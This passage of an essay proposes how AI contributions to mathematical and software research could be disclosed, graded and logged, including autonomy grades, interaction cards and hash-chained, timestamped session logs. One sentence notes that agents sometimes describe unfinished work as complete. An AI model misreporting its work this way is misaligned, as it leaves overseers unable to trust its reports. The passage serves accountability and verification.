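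Huiberts would like authors to report how many times they prompted each model, how often it produced the key ideas, what the work cost, and which strategies and papers they suggested to it, and to publish all the raw transcripts. Huiberts also wants them to ask the model where its ideas came from and check whether the answer is true. Some of this information has to be collected before the paper is public, because after that, when someone repeats the prompt, the model may take its answer from the paper. As a good example, Huiberts points to Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who explained in a talk and an online note how they had obtained their AI-assisted result on 3SUM, a famous problem about how fast a computer can find three numbers that add up to zero, though Huiberts would have liked to see all of the explanation in the paper.

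These are only examples, and they leave out who chose the problem and who checked the proof. They are still the most useful of the proposals for measuring uplift, because they include a baseline that most announcements lack, the share of sessions that produce the key idea without help.

Woit's *A Modest Proposal*, a response to the Navier–Stokes announcement, argues that mathematicians should demand that OpenAI document which agents and training data it used, and what prompts it gave the agents and when. This documentation would help settle who had which idea first and let others adopt the method. It would also help journals, which might treat a result from the prompt "solve problem X" differently from one that needed original human insight.

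A commenter named Andrew objected that anyone can recheck a computer-verified proof, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration reproducible. Woit replied that mathematicians need to understand how the new tools produce results to deal with them, and that reproducibility isn't the point. Andrew is right that anyone can recheck the proof, but Lean can't check a company's claim that its model needed very little help.

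The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) has much broader support. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. It calls on mathematicians to include a section on "Tool and computational resource disclosure" in their papers, but doesn't specify the form. It is firmer about attribution, saying that because models often fail to cite the work they draw on, authors should search for the sources of an idea and say explicitly if they can't find a satisfactory attribution. That rule would have applied to the First Proof solutions that followed a published proof line by line without citing it.

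Even a short disclosure can be informative if it separates the kinds of work. Liu declares that the philosophical views are the author's own and that AI tools generated the tables and figures under the author's direction, polished the prose, helped find references and taught the author some of the computer science. The declaration doesn't name the tools or include any prompts, but this matters less for a survey than for a proof.

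Publishers mostly agree with the Leiden group that credit and responsibility belong to people. ITCS, a conference in theoretical computer science, accepts only humans as authors, and ICLR, a machine learning conference, treats a model's plagiarism or substantial falsehood as the authors' own violation. ACM's updated policy, quoted in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, no longer requires authors to disclose help with writing, but it requires the methods section to describe any AI use in the research itself, including coding. AISTATS, another machine learning conference, rejects papers without an AI Use Statement, even if the authors used no AI. People can therefore publish work they produced by prompting if they disclose it as required and answer for it, but they may not own the copyright. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship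 Case* (2026), the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone are not enough for protection, because they convey unprotectable ideas and current tools give the user too little control over the output. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case in which the applicant had named an AI system as the sole author of an image. How much a person has to add is less clear. Wallis notes that the Office denied protection to images in two cases although their creators had written many detailed prompts, and in late May a federal court in Colorado was still considering whether prompting can ever be enough (Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026)).

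### Grades for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose grading each AI-assisted result in mathematics on two scales. The scale for autonomy has three levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example from Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People produced the core mathematics, and AI made at most minor contributions. | A paper on decision processes in which Aletheia improved one bound |
| C, collaboration | Both contributed something essential. | A paper for which Aletheia outlined the strategy and two mathematicians worked out the proof |
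| A, essentially autonomous | AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention. | A calculation of certain constants in geometry, called eigenweights |

The significance scale runs from 0 (negligible novelty) through 1 (minor novelty), 2 (publishable) and 3 (a major advance) to 4 (a landmark). The eigenweights paper is an A2, and the four new Erdős solutions are A0 or A1. Separating the scales prevents the common mistake of assuming that a result must be important because an agent worked alone. In March 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result close to level 3. Two months later, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. According to Liu, many mathematicians thought the disproof worthy of a top journal.

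The letters cover only the mathematical content, so they leave out most of the human pushing and selection. The zeta-function result could reasonably get an A, even though a person kept urging Claude on for days. If a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the AI contributes no mathematics, the result is an H even if the research would never have happened without the AI. A grade therefore records who supplied the mathematical content, but it is a poor measure of how much the AI helped.

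Feng and colleagues supplement the grades with a "Human-AI Interaction Card", a short list of what the person asked and what the model answered, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. In the card for the eigenweights paper, the person makes three requests, asking for the constants for one family of cases, then a second, then a third, and the model solves each one. The format is good because readers can see at once that the person supplied the subgoals but no method.

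The card doesn't show how the mathematicians came to ask the question. An earlier model had unexpectedly solved a special case on an internal benchmark, which encouraged them to ask for the general case. On most problems in the wider effort, the models made no progress alone. The card for the collaborative paper also leaves out that the researchers gave the same prompt to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. A line for discarded attempts would fix both omissions.

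A single letter, like a single level for a whole run, can hide large differences within a project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an AI model, places different parts of the development work from the second to the fourth of five levels of autonomy. Its contributors saw more scope for autonomy in execution than in design.

Another reason to publish the evidence along with the grade is that the people reporting a result may have an incentive to exaggerate what the AI did. AI companies obviously do, and Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians do too, because a result attracts far more attention if an AI seems to deserve the credit. So even when people play down their own contribution, their account isn't always reliable.

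### What commit labels and session logs miss

Software developers already keep more records than mathematicians do. Git stores every commit with a name, a date and a message, and some coding agents can add a line naming themselves as co-author. Anyone can then search a project for the changes an agent helped make.

Such a label is useful for finding code that needs a closer look, but it's a poor measure of autonomy. In the checkout run, the final commit would name the agent whether or not the developer had suspected the product images. The label would also be the same if the agent had only saved a change that the developer had typed. Code that a developer pastes from a chatbot may have no label at all. Teams often combine many commits into one before merging them, which can remove both the labels and the order of events. Failed attempts usually never reach the shared code, so nobody can count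 them there. Git's dates are also unreliable, because whoever makes a commit can set them.

A session log, the saved record of one conversation with an agent, supplies much of this missing information. It normally contains the human messages, the agent's commands and their results. Readers can see that the hint about the tax table came at hour 14, and that the agent had been looking in the wrong file until then. But a large project may have hundreds of sessions, as Schwartz's physics calculation did, and the log of one session won't show that the developer copied an idea from another session. Session logs also leave out changes a colleague made to the harness and advice somebody gave over lunch.

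Adding a session number and the harness version to each commit label would help readers trace a suspicious line of code to the conversation that produced it. Agents can also help keep records. In the most autonomous arrangement in *The Agentic Researcher*, the agent updates a structured report and a to-do list after its experiments. These notes are much easier to read than a log, but they shouldn't replace it, because agents sometimes describe unfinished work as complete.

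### When logs are long, secret or altered

OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Reading them all at one second each would take a month without sleep. Human messages are a much smaller part of most logs. The researcher in the virtual cell contest typed 302 in a month, which someone could read in an evening. A report can therefore have three layers: a page like the one for the billing program, a list of every human message with the agent's messages just before and after it, and the full log for anyone who doubts the first two. Readers need the surrounding messages to understand a human message like "try the seventh". They can easily check that the list is complete by using software to count the human messages in the full log.

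Confidentiality is a more serious objection. The billing logs contain customers' names and perhaps passwords, and a mathematician's logs may contain ideas for the next paper. Removing a few passages is often enough, if the report marks and explains each gap. Companies may also want to protect their methods, and delaying publication can help. Liu recalls that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, and the paper on its methods followed in 2025.

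If the company won't accept even a later release, it can deposit the full log with a trusted third party, such as a university or a mathematical society. An expert there would read the log in confidence and answer agreed questions, for example whether any human message contained a mathematical idea. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI offered to show its prompts to Buckmaster and Alpöge, but a neutral reader would have been more useful to everyone outside the dispute.

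Nobody can force a company to do this. Another commenter on Woit's post, who signs as S, argues that mathematicians have no leverage over the AI companies and that even a complete boycott would barely affect the companies' income. S is probably right about announcements on a company's own website, but conferences and journals have some leverage over authors who want to publish with them. Readers can also decline to believe an autonomy claim that comes without records.

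Logs are also easy to edit, so a person who regrets a hint can delete it without leaving a visible gap. To make such edits detectable, the harness can compute a hash every hour, which is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the log. Each hash also covers the previous one, and the harness sends it straight to an outside service that records the time. If someone later deletes a message from hour 14, hashes recomputed from that point on won't match the recorded ones. The hashes don't reveal what is in the log, so a company can publish them while keeping the log secret.

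In the Navier–Stokes dispute, such hashes would have let OpenAI prove the dates of its prompts and Buckmaster and Alpöge prove the dates of their drafts.

A timestamped log can still mislead if it covers only part of the work. A team could steer an agent to a solution over 11 runs, put what it learned into a better prompt, and publish only the log of the twelfth run, which would show no human input after the prompt and have hashes that all matched. The remedy is to register each run when it starts by sending a hash of the prompt to the same outside service under the project's name. Readers would then see twelve registered runs and one published log, and could ask about the other eleven. A dishonest team could still do its early runs on an unregistered machine, but it would have to plan the deception from the beginning, which is much harder than leaving out a few failed attempts afterward.
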